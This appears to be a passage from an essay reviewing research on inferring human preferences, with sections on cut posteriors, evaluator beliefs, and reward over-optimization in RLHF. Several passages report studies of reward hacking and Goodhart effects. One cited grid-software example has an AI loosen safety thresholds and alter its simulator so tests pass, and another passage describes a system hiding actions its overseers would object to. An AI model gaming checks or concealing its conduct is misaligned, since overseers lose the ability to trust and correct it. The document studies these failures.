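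Training an AI to predict people better can therefore leave its account of their preferences as wrong as before. The training may not even lead the AI to represent the process behind their behaviour. Steinhardt and Evans point out that language models built around grammatical trees predicted text less well than models that simply learned which words tend to follow which, though researchers had expected the opposite.

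Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an AI needs "normative assumptions", meaning assumptions about people's rewards or planners that it cannot get from observation alone. They see some hope of finding these, because people often agree about when someone else is being irrational and so must already share assumptions of this kind.

### What extra assumptions can achieve

In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) made an early attempt to learn biases from data. They assumed that a person plans the same way across similar tasks, and added one of two assumptions: either the AI knows the person's reward function in some of the tasks, or the person is close to optimal.

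The planner was a neural network. When the AI knew the rewards for some tasks, it trained the network to reproduce the person's behaviour in those tasks, then used it to infer the rewards in the others. When it knew none of the rewards, it first trained the network to imitate an optimal planner, then adjusted the network and its estimates of the rewards together.

Shah and colleagues tested these methods in simulated grid worlds with twelve kinds of demonstrator. Some were short-sighted or overconfident, and half of the twelve also made random errors. They scored each method by the reward the AI obtained when it planned with its inferred reward function, as a share of the maximum.

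| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Assume the person is optimal | 67% |
| Assume the person is Boltzmann-rational | 80% |
| Learn the planner from tasks with known rewards | 90% |
| Learn the planner and rewards together, starting from a near-optimal planner | 86% |
| Learn the planner and rewards together, with no such starting point | 3% |

The last row is what one would expect from Armstrong and Mindermann's result. Without some basis for assuming people try to get what they want, the algorithm cannot distinguish a person who seeks a reward from one who avoids it.

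Learning the bias helped, but the neural network was not a very good planner. For an optimal demonstrator, an exact planning algorithm with the right human model scored 98%, while the learned planners scored around 87%. The same algorithm, still assuming optimality, scored at least 96% with overconfident and underconfident people who made no random errors, but only 9% with a Boltzmann-rational person. So the effect of a wrong human model ranged from almost harmless to disastrous, even within one set of simple tasks. An AI could also score well by finding the best square on the grid without understanding the person's other preferences.

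Steinhardt and Evans describe someone who keeps forgetting their passwords, and warn that an algorithm might infer that they enjoy resetting them. Recent work models particular limitations in more detail. *More Than Irrational* (Zhu, Katt and Kaski, 2025) models forgetting directly. Its simulated user has to look at an object in one room, remember it, and then walk to the matching object at one end of a corridor. At every step, the user has some probability of losing each memory of having seen the object. The user otherwise plans as well as possible, allowing for this forgetting.

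Different rates of forgetting produce recognizably different behaviour. With a perfect memory, the user looks once and goes straight to the right end. At a forgetting rate of 40%, the user looks several times before leaving. At 70%, the user sometimes forgets on the way and goes back to check. A user who forgets everything immediately guesses without looking.

The algorithm tracks many possible forgetting rates and, for each, many possible versions of what the user currently remembers. It gives more weight to those that predicted the user's latest action. After 100 steps, its estimate of the forgetting rate was off by less than 0.01 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. Zhu and colleagues also trained an assistant that used these estimates. It mostly left alone users who had good memories, reminded forgetful users of what they had seen, and told those with almost no memory which way to go.

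This shows that an AI can learn a bias quickly when it has the right kind of model. But Zhu and colleagues gave the algorithm the dynamics, the general form of the memory problem and the user's goal, so it had to infer only the user's limitation and current beliefs, not their preferences. One way to infer preferences as well, suggested by Shah and colleagues' method, is to learn a person's biases in tasks where their goal is clear, then use those biases to interpret their behaviour where it is not. This works only if the biases carry over between tasks, but Shah and colleagues expect people to have different biases in different kinds of task.

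The inference also depends heavily on the assumption about the goal. A user who goes back to look at the object may have forgotten it, or may remember it and enjoy looking at it. Zhu and colleagues' algorithm rules out the second possibility by assuming that the user wants only to reach the right end of the corridor as quickly as possible.

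## Can knowledge of the world be separated from knowledge of people?

An algorithm can tell that someone has forgotten which object they saw only if it knows where the rooms are and which end of the corridor matches the object. Interpreting behaviour always takes knowledge of this kind, which suggests an objection to the whole idea of a cut:

1. To infer what a person wants from a choice, an AI has to know what the options were and what each would have led to.
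2. This is knowledge of the world.
3. The human model therefore depends on the world model.
4. No method can therefore separate the two, so a cut between them is impossible.

The argument holds up to step 3, but step 4 does not follow, because a cut keeps the human model's dependence on the world model. In Liu and Goudie's terms, the world model is a parent module and the human model is its child, and information still passes from parent to child.

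The objection would hold against the cut only if the dependence ran in the other direction, so that an AI could not learn about the world without already having a model of people. That kind of dependence is common. But even the one-way dependence that a cut allows has a drawback.

### Mistakes that people can no longer correct

Steinhardt and Evans imagined someone walking to a café without knowing that it had closed. In a variant of their example, the café is open and the AI is wrong instead. A street camera shows a window that looks dark because the glass is tinted, and the AI estimates a 95% chance that the café has gone out of business. It then sees a woman walk there every morning and tries to infer from her route alone whether she is after coffee or exercise.

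The AI initially gives an 80% chance that she wants coffee. Its model of her assumes that she knows whether the café is open. If she wants coffee, the model predicts that she will walk towards the café on 90% of mornings when it is open and 5% when it is closed. If she wants exercise, it predicts that she will walk that way on 20% of mornings in either case.

| | Café is open | She wants coffee |
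|---|---|---|
| Before the first walk | 5% | 80% |
| Joint posterior, after 1 walk | 33% | 65% |
| Joint posterior, after 10 walks | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| Cut posterior, after 1 walk | 5% | 52% |
| Cut posterior, after 10 walks | 5% | 5% |

The human model is correct here. The joint posterior uses her walks to correct the camera's evidence about the café. Under the cut, the AI's belief about the café depends only on the camera. Each further walk then counts as evidence that she isn't going for coffee, because few people keep walking to a café that has shut down to get coffee. By the tenth morning, the AI is 95% sure that she walks for exercise. More data about her have made its beliefs about her less accurate, and only more data about the café would improve them.

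Zolnouri and Cayci (2026), in *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics*, traced this kind of error mathematically. Their learner can't observe the state of the world directly. It estimates the state with a learned model that is slightly wrong, and then infers rewards from human comparisons without revising that model. They proved a limit on the error in the inferred reward. Part of it shrinks as people supply more comparisons, but another part comes from the world model and remains however many comparisons there are. (A third part comes from a technical device that keeps the estimate stable.)

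They also worked out when errors in the learner's beliefs pile up. Each new observation passes through the wrong model and adds some error, while older errors fade. Under their conditions,

expected error in beliefs after t steps ≤ c × (1 − αᵗ) / (1 − α)

Here c reflects how wrong the model is, and α depends on how quickly the influence of the world's earlier state fades and how clearly the sensors distinguish between states. If c is 0.01, the error is at most 0.02 when α is 0.5 and at most 0.1 when α is 0.9. If α is 1 or more, the theorem gives no guarantee. The result also assumes that the model could represent the true world, and an AI usually can't count on that.

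### Facts learned from other people

Most of what anyone knows about the world comes from other people. An AI can't run its own trial of every drug, for example, so suppose it learns about one from doctors' reports. It puts the reports with its trusted data because they are about a drug, not about what anybody wants.

In fact the drug does nothing. Of 1,000 patients who take it, 500 recover, as they would have done anyway. The doctors report every recovery but only a quarter of the failures, perhaps because disappointed patients don't come back. The AI receives 500 reports of recovery and 125 of failure, so it concludes that 80% of patients recover, and it would conclude the same from ten times as many reports collected the same way.

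An AI that knew the doctors' habits could correct for them by counting each failure four times. But this knowledge is a model of people, and the AI needs it before it can learn anything about the drug:

P(reports | drug's effect) = the sum over outcomes of P(reports | outcomes) × P(outcomes | drug's effect)

The first factor inside the sum describes doctors, so the AI already uses a model of people to interpret the "direct" data. Cutting the feedback from preference data does not protect against errors in that model. The AI could distrust the doctors' reports too, but it would then know very little medicine.

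It may be better to put the boundary between claims that someone can check and claims that nobody can. Hospitals can learn how doctors report by comparing their reports with trial results, laboratory tests and death records. There is no comparable record of what people really want. An AI could therefore use several modules in sequence. It would learn the effects of some drugs from trials, then learn how doctors report from their reports on those drugs. It could then interpret reports on untested drugs, and infer preferences last, without letting them affect the earlier conclusions. Liu and Goudie's framework allows chains of modules, but this use of it is an extrapolation, and it works only if doctors report on untested drugs the same way they report on tested ones.

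Some researchers deliberately ask people for facts about the world. *RENEW* (2026) trains a model of the dynamics by having people compare two clips and pick the more realistic one. The method replaces the reward in the standard preference formula with the probability of the clip under the dynamics model. The choice of question matters a great deal. If a faulty world model lets an agent teleport through the walls of a maze, someone judging success may prefer the clip with the teleporting because the agent reaches the goal sooner, while someone judging realism will reject it.

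Judgements of realism have their own biases, however. People tend to ignore or underestimate inertia when they predict how a thrown object will move, according to research cited in *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018). An AI that learned mechanics from such judgements could learn the same mistake, and a cut placed after that stage would prevent later stages from correcting it.

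### People as part of the world

To forecast traffic, the spread of an infection or whether a patient will finish a course of pills, an AI has to predict what people will do. It learns this from their behaviour, so the trusted side of a cut can't exclude behavioural data altogether.

A trusted model of the world may be able to predict people's behaviour without including theories about what they want. It would treat behaviour as a regularity like the tides, recording how often people do a given thing in a given situation. A separate, suspect model could then interpret the same behaviour to infer people's preferences.

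This arrangement lets the AI test its predictive model against what happens, and a wrong theory of preferences can't distort that model. It would also recover some of the evidence that was lost to the cut in the bridge example. Suppose the AI has records of 200 earlier bridges where three drivers in a row turned off, and engineers found 50 of those bridges unsafe. For a new bridge with three detours, the AI can estimate the risk at 25% without assuming anything about what drivers know or want. Rumours caused some of the earlier detours, so the estimate already allows for them. Afolabi and colleagues used a similar approach when they learned from recorded encounters how drivers react to pedestrians.

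The estimate is reliable only to the extent that the new bridge resembles the old ones. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) studied how far an observer can predict an agent in circumstances the agent has not met before. They were writing about AI agents, but their mathematics applies to any agent that picks the best action according to its own model of the world.

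Bellot and colleagues give the example of a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, where the outcome is related to the patient's blood pressure. They construct two models that the system might be using internally, both of which match everything an observer could record about ordinary patients. The models differ when every patient also takes a second drug that fixes their blood pressure at one level. Under one model, the first treatment then succeeds 20% of the time and the second 80%, while under the other model the rates are 80% and 40%. The system's choice for these patients depends on which model it has, and an observer could not learn that by watching it treat ordinary patients.

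They also proved a condition under which an observer can rule out at least one action in the new circumstances. Roughly, this is easier if those circumstances were already common in the data. So a predictive model of people is most reliable in familiar situations, but an AI that changes people's lives on a large scale will keep creating unfamiliar ones.

Predicting behaviour in an unfamiliar situation usually requires inferring what people believe and want, which brings interpretation back into the trusted module. *Learning Dynamic Belief Graphs for Theory-of-mind Reasoning* (2026) describes a system that infers people's beliefs without being told what they are, then uses them to predict actions. It often matched or outperformed other systems at predicting actions, and changing an inferred belief systematically changed its predictions. Several tests involved a single step and a few beliefs.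 If such a system forecasts actions successfully, that is a good reason to trust its forecasts but a weaker reason to trust the beliefs it inferred.

The new boundary does not help the interpretive model. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that even perfect prediction leaves preferences undetermined. Both models also learn from the same behaviour, so the problem Pompe and Jacob found with shared data would arise here too.

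### What a person thinks will happen

Steinhardt and Evans give the example of someone who takes a drug that is widely known to be ineffective. The person may believe that it works, may have picked up the wrong pill, or may want the side effects. To keep such explanations apart, an AI has to distinguish the facts from its own beliefs about them and from the person's:

| | In the example | What the AI uses it for | Main evidence |
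|---|---|---|---|
| True dynamics | The drug does nothing | Not directly available | None that is complete |
| The AI's estimate | The drug probably does nothing | Planning its own actions | Trials and other direct data |
| Subjective dynamics | The person may think it works | Interpreting the person | What the person does and says |

A cut protects the AI's estimate. The subjective dynamics belong on the suspect side, because the evidence for them is human behaviour.

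People can be wrong about the current state of things as well as about what follows from an action. In *Inferring World Belief States in Dynamic Real-World Environments*, Kolb, Garg and colleagues (2026) had a robot estimate what a human teammate believed about a household as the two moved around it. They tested the method in simulation and extended it to a real robot.

In their work on subjective dynamics, Reddy and colleagues assumed that people who fail at a task often choose sensibly given a false belief about what their actions do. In their model, people are Boltzmann-rational but judge each action by the dynamics they believe to be true.

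Reddy and colleagues' algorithm takes a person's attempts at tasks with known goals and finds the dynamics under which those attempts make the most sense. It then uses these dynamics to infer what the person wants in new tasks. The real dynamics are either given or learned separately, so the person's mistakes never affect the algorithm's model of them. Information flows as it would in a cut, although Reddy and colleagues do not present the method that way.

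Observing a single task is not enough to infer what a person expects their actions to do, because any attempt at it could be explained by the person expecting every action to lead straight to the goal. Observing tasks with different goals rules this out, since no single set of dynamics can make every action lead straight to all of them. Another remedy is to assume that the person has mixed up the available actions, so that the effect they expect from each action is the real effect of one of them.

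The researchers first tested the algorithm on simulated people whose false beliefs they knew. In a seven-by-seven grid, some users mixed up the four movement buttons. The algorithm recovered what each user thought the buttons did, and it was more accurate when the mix-up was the same in every square than when it varied between squares. In a second test, the arrow keys controlled acceleration, but the user believed that they controlled speed and that there was no inertia. The algorithm recovered this belief too.

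They then tried to infer rewards from users with mixed-up buttons. A standard method failed when it assumed the users knew the real dynamics, but learned accurate rewards when it used the dynamics that the researchers' algorithm had inferred. They also tried a version of the joint method by Herman and colleagues that learned the rewards and the subjective dynamics together. It did better than chance but much worse than learning the beliefs first, from tasks with known goals.

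Finally, twelve people played Lunar Lander, 45 rounds with help and 45 without. Players tended to crash, as if they underestimated gravity, and the algorithm inferred that they were playing as though the game ran more slowly than it did. The assistant worked out where each player expected a command to take the craft and issued the command that would really take it there. With help, players landed successfully significantly more often and crashed significantly less often. On a seven-point scale, their agreement that the game carried out their intended actions rose from 2.75 to 5.25. They also gave 84 commands a minute, up from 18.

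This is indirect evidence about the players' beliefs, which can't be observed. The assisted craft flew 30% slower on average, and a slower craft may be easier to land whatever the player believes. Reddy and colleagues also suggest that people may know the real dynamics but plan with a simplified version because the full one is too demanding. That would make little difference to inferring where a player wants to go. The models of belief were small, with at most seven parameters in the tasks with continuous movement. The method also needs tasks where the goal is already known, which are easy to find in a game but harder to find for the values that matter most.

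### What an evaluator thinks the AI did

When people rate an AI's work, the beliefs that matter are often their beliefs about the AI. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) recounts an early experiment in which evaluators watched videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball, but the evaluators thought it had grasped the ball and rated it highly. If the AI knew what they believed, it could attribute the high rating to grasping, which is what they approved of.

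Lang and Forré express this algebraically. They describe each piece of behaviour by its features, and assume that an evaluator's score is the sum of the features the evaluator *believes* are present, each multiplied by how much the evaluator values it. The AI finds the values that explain the scores, then applies them to the features that are actually present.

Lang and Forré give an example about computer code, which is shown here with made-up scores. Suppose an evaluator gives 2 points to a valid program with a security hole that they failed to notice. They believe that validity is its only relevant feature. An AI that knows this can still learn from the mistaken rating that validity is worth 2. The evaluator then sees another valid program, notices the hole in it, and gives it −3. The AI can infer that a security hole is worth −5, so the first program also deserves −3.

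If the evaluator had never noticed a security hole in any program, the scores would have fitted a value of −5 for security holes as well as a value of +5. Lang and Forré define the ambiguity as all the differences in the true value of behaviour that would not change any score. They prove that the ambiguity disappears if the features that evaluators believe they see, taken over all the examples, can be combined to reproduce the features of anything the AI might do. In practice, evaluators can miss a problem often, as long as they notice each possible kind of problem at least sometimes.

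All this assumes that the AI knows exactly what evaluators believe, which Lang and Forré consider unrealistic. They therefore introduce "belief model covering". A model covers the true one if, for any values the person might have under the true model, it can reproduce both the scores they would give and the real worth of the behaviour. If a covering model also leaves no ambiguity, the AI will infer the right values without knowing the true model. A covering model always has at least as much ambiguity as the true one, and making the model more flexible may add more.

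In their worked example, a hand and a button sit in a two-by-two grid. The evaluator sees the grid from below, so they can't tell the upper row from the lower one. If the model lets mirror-image arrangements differ in value, an ambiguity remains because the evaluator can't see which arrangement occurred. The ambiguity disappears if the model assumes that people value both arrangements equally. That assumption is sensible, but it is about people's values and doesn't come from the scores.

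For real systems, they suggest using a large AI model's internal representations as the list of features, together with a second version of the model that sees only what the evaluator would. They call this second version the most speculative part of their proposal and report no experiments. The approach also needs an accurate account of what the AI really did, and a cut could help protect that account from the evaluator's mistakes.

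### Values defined in other people's concepts

So far, the AI and the person have disagreed about facts but described the world in the same terms. John Wentworth's essay *The Pointers Problem* argues that we can't assume they share those terms. People care about things like trees, cars and other people's happiness, which they never perceive directly but infer from what they see and hear. These are variables in people's models of the world, and an AI's model may not contain them.

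Some of the things people care about may not exist. A person who cares about the happiness of ghosts wants the ghosts to be happy, and doesn't just want to believe that they are. If there are no ghosts, it is unclear what an AI should do about that wish.

The AI also can't simply aim for whatever people approve of when they see it. Wentworth imagines an AI that shows someone pictures from various possible worlds, some of which have a genocide taking place, and asks for a ranking. The person ranks one of these worlds low if the pictures happen to include news coverage of mass graves, and otherwise doesn't notice the genocide. The AI may conclude that people prefer a world where a genocide goes unreported to one where it is reported.

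This creates a dilemma, which the essay calls a "rock and a hard place". If the AI adopts the person's model of the world, that model's errors will make its predictions worse. If it uses a better model, the things the person values may not be defined in it. With a cut, the AI uses the better model, and the formula then assumes that preferences v are about the AI's states w. Someone still has to translate between those states and the person's concepts, and neither sensor data nor choices provide that translation directly.

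For many concepts, the translation may not be hard. Wentworth notes that trees form a pattern that helps to predict the world, so even an alien intelligence would probably recognize it. There is also some reason to think that missing concepts will rarely be an insurmountable problem. People who don't know about bacteria still don't want to be ill, and an AI that does know about bacteria can protect them from illness without first teaching them biology.

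A commenter on the essay challenges the goal of protecting an AI's beliefs from people's. An AI that believes the moon is made of blue cheese may make plans that a person has good reason not to trust, even if it knows that person's values perfectly. The commenter concludes that an AI should learn people's starting assumptions about the world as well as their values, using the assumptions they would endorse on reflection rather than those their behaviour reveals. If people would on reflection trust the AI's evidence, an AI using their assumptions would trust it too, so nothing would be lost. This view is compatible with a cut that keeps out rumours and careless mistakes, but harder to reconcile with one that prevents people from ever correcting the AI's beliefs about the world.

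Even an AI with accurate beliefs could fail to express them in human terms. Suppose it knows that a bridge has a painted-over crack and that the bridge looks sound on the inspection camera. An engineer asks whether the bridge is safe. The AI could translate what it knows about the crack into the engineer's terms and answer no. Or it could predict what the engineer would conclude from the camera image and answer yes.

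The two methods give the same answer whenever the camera gives a true picture, so we can't tell from ordinary training examples which one the AI has learned. The second may be easier to learn, because it needs only a model of how the engineer reasons from pictures, not a way to translate between two different descriptions of the world. A cut would not prevent this failure, because it protects the AI's belief about the bridge, which is already correct.

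Lang and Forré mention work by Christiano and colleagues on building a "reporter", a system that people could question about specific things an AI knows. To train one, developers could include cases where they had deliberately made the camera show something false and knew the true answer. That would penalize a reporter that just predicts what people will conclude, but only for the kinds of deception that the developers could set up and check.

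## Does the separation still protect anything when an agent optimizes hard?

The guarantee behind a cut posterior applies to estimation, and it assumes that nobody chose the data or the questions to exploit the model's mistakes. An agent that picks the option with the highest estimated value from a huge number of options comes close to exploiting those mistakes, since an estimate can be high because the option is good or because the estimate is wrong.

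A wrong human model is a problem even if nobody acts on it, but strong optimization makes it worse by selecting options that the model rates too highly. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls the misspecification in RLHF "decision-dependent" because training changes which answers a chatbot gives, and therefore where the reward model has to extrapolate. The worst cases that Hong and colleagues constructed were unlikely to arise by chance, but a search for high estimates makes such cases more likely.

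### Choosing the best of a million

Suppose an AI has a perfect world model, so it knows exactly what each of its plans would lead to. Its only errors concern how much people would value the results. Each plan's estimated value is its true value plus an independent error. The true value and the error each follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The AI picks the plan with the highest estimate.

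| Plans compared | Estimated value of the chosen plan | Its true value | True value of the best plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 3.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.9 | 3.4 | 4.9 |

True values and errors vary equally, so on average half of the winning estimate is true value and half is error. The AI overrates its choice by an average of about 2.3 with 1,000 plans and about 3.4 with a million, although its errors average zero over all the plans. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes this effect in business decisions, where the project with the highest estimated value tends to return less than estimated.

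The true value of the chosen plan still rises here as the AI searches harder. The AI can also correct its expectations if it knows that errors vary as much as true values. By Bayes' rule, it should then halve every estimate, which makes it right on average about the plan it picks. But if it thinks the errors have a standard deviation of only 0.5, it multiplies each estimate by 0.8 instead, and expects 5.5 from a plan whose true value is 3.4.

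A mistake of this kind can also lead to a worse choice. Say there are 1,000 familiar plans, with errors of typical size 0.5, and 1,000 unusual ones, with errors of typical size 2. The unusual plan with the highest estimate scores about 7.2, but its true value is about 1.4. The familiar plan with the highest estimate scores only 3.6, but its true value is 2.9. An AI that chooses by these estimates alone will nearly always pick an unusual plan. To do better, it has to know where its human model is unreliable, and a cut does not provide that information.

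### When rare errors are enormous

Very large errors are extremely rare under a normal distribution. Suppose instead that the chance of an error bigger than x is 1/x², for any x above 1. The largest error is then typically about 40 among 1,000 plans and about 1,200 among a million, while the best true value among a million plans is still only 4.9. The AI therefore picks the plan it has misjudged most, which on average is hardly better than one picked at random.

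Errors like these are heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance of an extreme value falls more slowly than any exponential. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that if the errors are independent of true value and have a sufficiently heavier tail than true value does, the average true value of the options that pass falls back to the average for all options as the AI insists on higher estimates. If the errors have light enough tails and true value has no upper limit, the average true value of the options that pass rises without limit instead.

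Goodhart's law is the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) finds only a weak version of the law when errors are normally distributed. When errors follow a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, it finds that estimates and true values are negatively correlated among the top-scoring options, so past some point a higher score tends to mean a lower true value.

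Kwa and colleagues also tested two real reward models. One scored 16,000 pieces of text from a chatbot, and the scores were roughly normally distributed. The researchers then searched for strings that this model would score unusually highly. The strings they found scored only a little higher than ordinary text, and the chatbot would almost never have produced them. These results are mildly reassuring, but the tests measured the rewards, not the errors in them, and the researchers say that errors and true value are probably not independent in practice.

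Without independence, no error needs to be enormous. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three possible answers to a question:

| Answer | How often the system gives it | True quality | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| B | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| C | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

On ordinary answers the reward looks informative, because it ranks A above B and C hardly ever comes up. If the system draws several answers and keeps the one with the highest reward, average quality rises at first and then falls. It is 0.74 with one draw and 0.84 with four, because the system usually finds an A. It falls to 0.81 with ten draws, and with a hundred it is 0.47, because C has almost certainly turned up by then. A developer who tested only up to four draws would see steady improvement.

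### Over-optimized rewards in practice

Learned rewards do behave this way. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recounts the best-known study, in which Gao, Schulman and Hilton optimized chatbots against an imperfect reward model and judged the results with a stronger one that stood in for people's real preferences. The stronger model's score eventually fell, both when they trained the chatbot on the reward and when they only picked the best of many answers, so the effect does not depend on one training method.

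Researchers now treat this as an expected stage of training. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) summarizes several years of results showing that training on a learned reward first improves a model by people's own standards and then over-optimizes. The remedies it lists include combining several reward models and constraining the optimization. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) examines how much improvement a given number of human comparisons can support, whatever method a developer uses to learn from them. This framing is useful because it treats the data as limiting how much optimization is safe.

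The true reward does not always rise at first. *Better Call Reward* (2026) trained a legal reasoning model on a reward for surface features of its answers. Over about 15,000 scored answers, that reward rose from −0.5 to +1.7, while the true reward stayed near zero. The surface features all moved in the intended direction. Since the reward was apparently designed by hand, this is evidence about optimizing a bad target more than about errors in learning one.

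How much harm a faulty reward does depends on which answers it gets wrong. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) sorts reward errors by their effect on training, which is sometimes helpful. The familiar harmful case is a bad answer that scores higher than the best one. A bad answer with a middling score can also do harm if it scores above the system's current average, because training can stall around it.

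### Staying close to familiar behaviour

RLHF usually protects against errors in the reward model by penalizing the chatbot for moving away from a base model, which is the chatbot before this stage of training. The penalty is the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the base model, measured here in nats (units based on the natural logarithm). The hope is that the reward model is accurate enough for answers like those the base model gives.

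Kwa and colleagues proved that this can fail when errors are heavy-tailed. For example, if the chance of an error exceeding x is 1/x², the base model produces an answer with an error above 1,000 about once in a million times. If the chatbot gives such answers 1% of the time and otherwise behaves as before, its average reward goes up by at least 10, while its divergence from the base model is less than 0.1 nats. If it instead gives answers with errors above a million once in 10,000 times, its average reward goes up by about 100, and the divergence falls to about 0.002 nats. In both cases the quality of nearly all its answers is unchanged. If the errors are light-tailed and independent, the penalty works in the sense that gradually loosening it leads to ever better results.

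Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, found another weakness, which does not depend on heavy tails. The base model predicts what people would write or do, so it resembles the predictive model of people that seemed a good candidate for the trusted side of a cut.

The weakness comes from the predictor's reasonable uncertainty about what people would do. Suppose people would never take some action X, but a predictor trained on their behaviour gives it a one-in-a-million chance. An agent that always takes X gets a penalty of only log(1,000,000), or about 14 nats, because the penalty measures divergence from the predictor. The agent's divergence from people's real behaviour would be infinite.

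Cohen and colleagues proved that an ideal Bayesian predictor will always leave openings like this:

1. Take any hypothesis about how people behave. There is a slightly longer one, which says that they behave that way until some event that has never happened before, and from then on do whatever best achieves the agent's goal.
2. Both hypotheses fit all past behaviour equally well, because the event has not happened yet.
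3. The predictor favours simpler hypotheses, so it gives the second one less weight, but the loss depends only on how much longer it is. Twenty extra bits reduce its weight to about a millionth of the first one's.
4. Once the event happens, the agent can follow the second hypothesis for the rest of its life, for a total cost of about 14 nats.

More data about people hardly helps. It makes simple unprecedented events rarer, but Cohen and colleagues proved that this happens more slowly than any computable rate. Their example is self-driving cars, which keep encountering road conditions absent from enormous datasets.

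Another experiment used a language model, Mixtral. An agent played a teacher in a written conversation and was rewarded when the student's replies sounded positive. The base model played the student and was also the model the teacher had to stay close to. When the teacher could diverge from the base model by 20 nats over the whole conversation, it learned to say nothing. The student then tended to say nothing too, and the scoring system gave each empty reply a neutral 0.5. Most of the divergence came at the start, because after a few silences the base model also gave further silence a higher probability. A teacher limited to 10 nats also shifted toward silence, but with less success.

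A budget of 10 nats allows behaviour that the base model would show about once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one real teacher in 22,000 would keep answering "I didn't want to bother you" with silence. Another language model that compared transcripts preferred the original teacher to the 20-nat teacher 89% of the time.

The theorem is about an idealized predictor that no computer could run. The experiment confirmed that an agent can steer a predictor into simple behaviour that people would not show, but it did not confirm the argument's claim that the most rewarding behaviour is simple in general.

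Cohen and colleagues propose a more pessimistic predictor as a remedy. It keeps every hypothesis that is still reasonably plausible, and assigns each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns it. Suppose three hypotheses give an ordinary action probabilities of 0.8, 0.9 and 1, and an unusual one 0.2, 0.1 and 0. The predictor uses 0.8 and 0, and the remaining 0.2 is the probability of requesting a person's help. If the truth is among the plausible hypotheses, staying close to this predictor is at least as strict as staying close to the people themselves. Requests for help become rarer over time, but nobody yet knows how to build a practical version.

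### Accurate knowledge and a wrong goal

An accurate world model can add to the danger of a wrong goal. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) studies an agent that knows exactly how its environment works and pursues a goal that only approximates what its designer wants, and compares it with an agent that acts at random. A randomly controlled robot falls over and lies there, while an extremely capable robot with an arbitrary goal rearranges the world to suit that goal.

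In the paper's main example, an AI maintains the software for an electricity grid, and its goal is to have few outages and pass the simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, triggered when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold. The AI loosens the thresholds, which reduces outages but raises the risk of a catastrophic blackout, and it alters the simulator so that the tests still pass. It can make both changes only because it understands the grid well.

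Marklund and colleagues also calculate how much a designer would have to tell the agent to make its goal safe:

bits of information about the designer's preferences ≥ (1 / attainability) × D

Attainability is the highest chance, averaged over possible environments, that a capable agent could bring about any one particular outcome. D is a divergence that grows as arbitrary goals score further below the level the designer counts as safe. If that level is 0.5, an arbitrary goal scores about 0.001, and attainability is one in a million, then D is about 4 bits and the designer has to supply at least 4 million bits.

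That is only half a megabyte, so the bound is not worrying at these values. Marklund and colleagues expect real values to be far more extreme, because a single outcome in their grid example is a complete record of everything the software will ever do. They also assume that learning the value of one outcome gives no information about the others, or none about outcomes outside a known group of similar ones. People's preferences follow broader patterns than this assumption allows, so the conclusion that safe goals require impossible amounts of information is much less secure than the comparison between competent and incompetent agents.

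As remedies, they suggest continuing to learn preferences while the agent acts, or limiting the agent's capabilities. They prove that with the right limit, even a poor goal can lead to better results than having no AI. They interpret the usual ways of imposing such a limit, including the penalty in RLHF, as restricting what the agent learns about its environment, whereas a cut is meant to protect what it learns.

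Developers also can't count on an AI's knowledge to correct its goal. In the talk *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment*, Anca Dragan of Google DeepMind recalls worrying ten years earlier that a robot told to clean a room would knock down someone's house of cards because it didn't know that people care about the cards. A language model can now provide that information if asked, but its optimization target comes from a reward model. Dragan's worry today is that the language model knows what people would object to, "but that's not the optimization target we give it."

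The obvious reply is to ask the model what people want and use its answers as the target, which Dragan finds promising but not yet reliable. In one example, a model asked to explain its answer rejected making people merely think they were happy. When the same question called for only a yes or no, the model approved of it.

Accurate beliefs about the world can make an AI safer even when its goal is doubtful, as the grid example shows. Suppose loosening the thresholds would cut outages from twenty a year to five but raise the yearly risk of a catastrophic blackout from 0.1% to 4%. An AI that forecasts both effects correctly can report the blackout risk to an engineer, who will refuse the change. If the AI wrongly expects the blackout risk to stay the same, it will still loosen the thresholds, because its goal counts only outages, and the engineer will get no warning.

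False beliefs limit an agent only if they discourage the harmful action. In Wei and colleagues' research, invented dangers did this by making the robots cautious, but false shortcuts made the expert's goal look easier to reach. Accurate forecasts help with checking a plan, whether the check is a rule against plans with more than a 1% risk of a blackout or a person deciding whether to allow an exception. A cut helps keep errors about people out of those forecasts, and I think this is the best argument for using one in a system that optimizes hard.

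The argument depends on the forecasts reaching the engineer unaltered. Dragan points out that a system that pursues a goal while knowing people would object has an incentive to hide what it is doing. A system that believed people wanted the result would have no such incentive, so people would get more chances to correct it. Ignorance of what people want helps in this case, but making the AI wrong about electricity grids would not produce that ignorance.

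### Data that the agent chooses

An agent's actions also affect what it observes next. Suppose an AI with a cut wrongly concludes that drivers love scenery and sends all traffic along the scenic route. Cars with sensors stop crossing the bridge, so the AI gets no new evidence about it. The cut still keeps human judgements out of the formula for the AI's beliefs about the world, but the mistake about people now determines which data those beliefs rest on.

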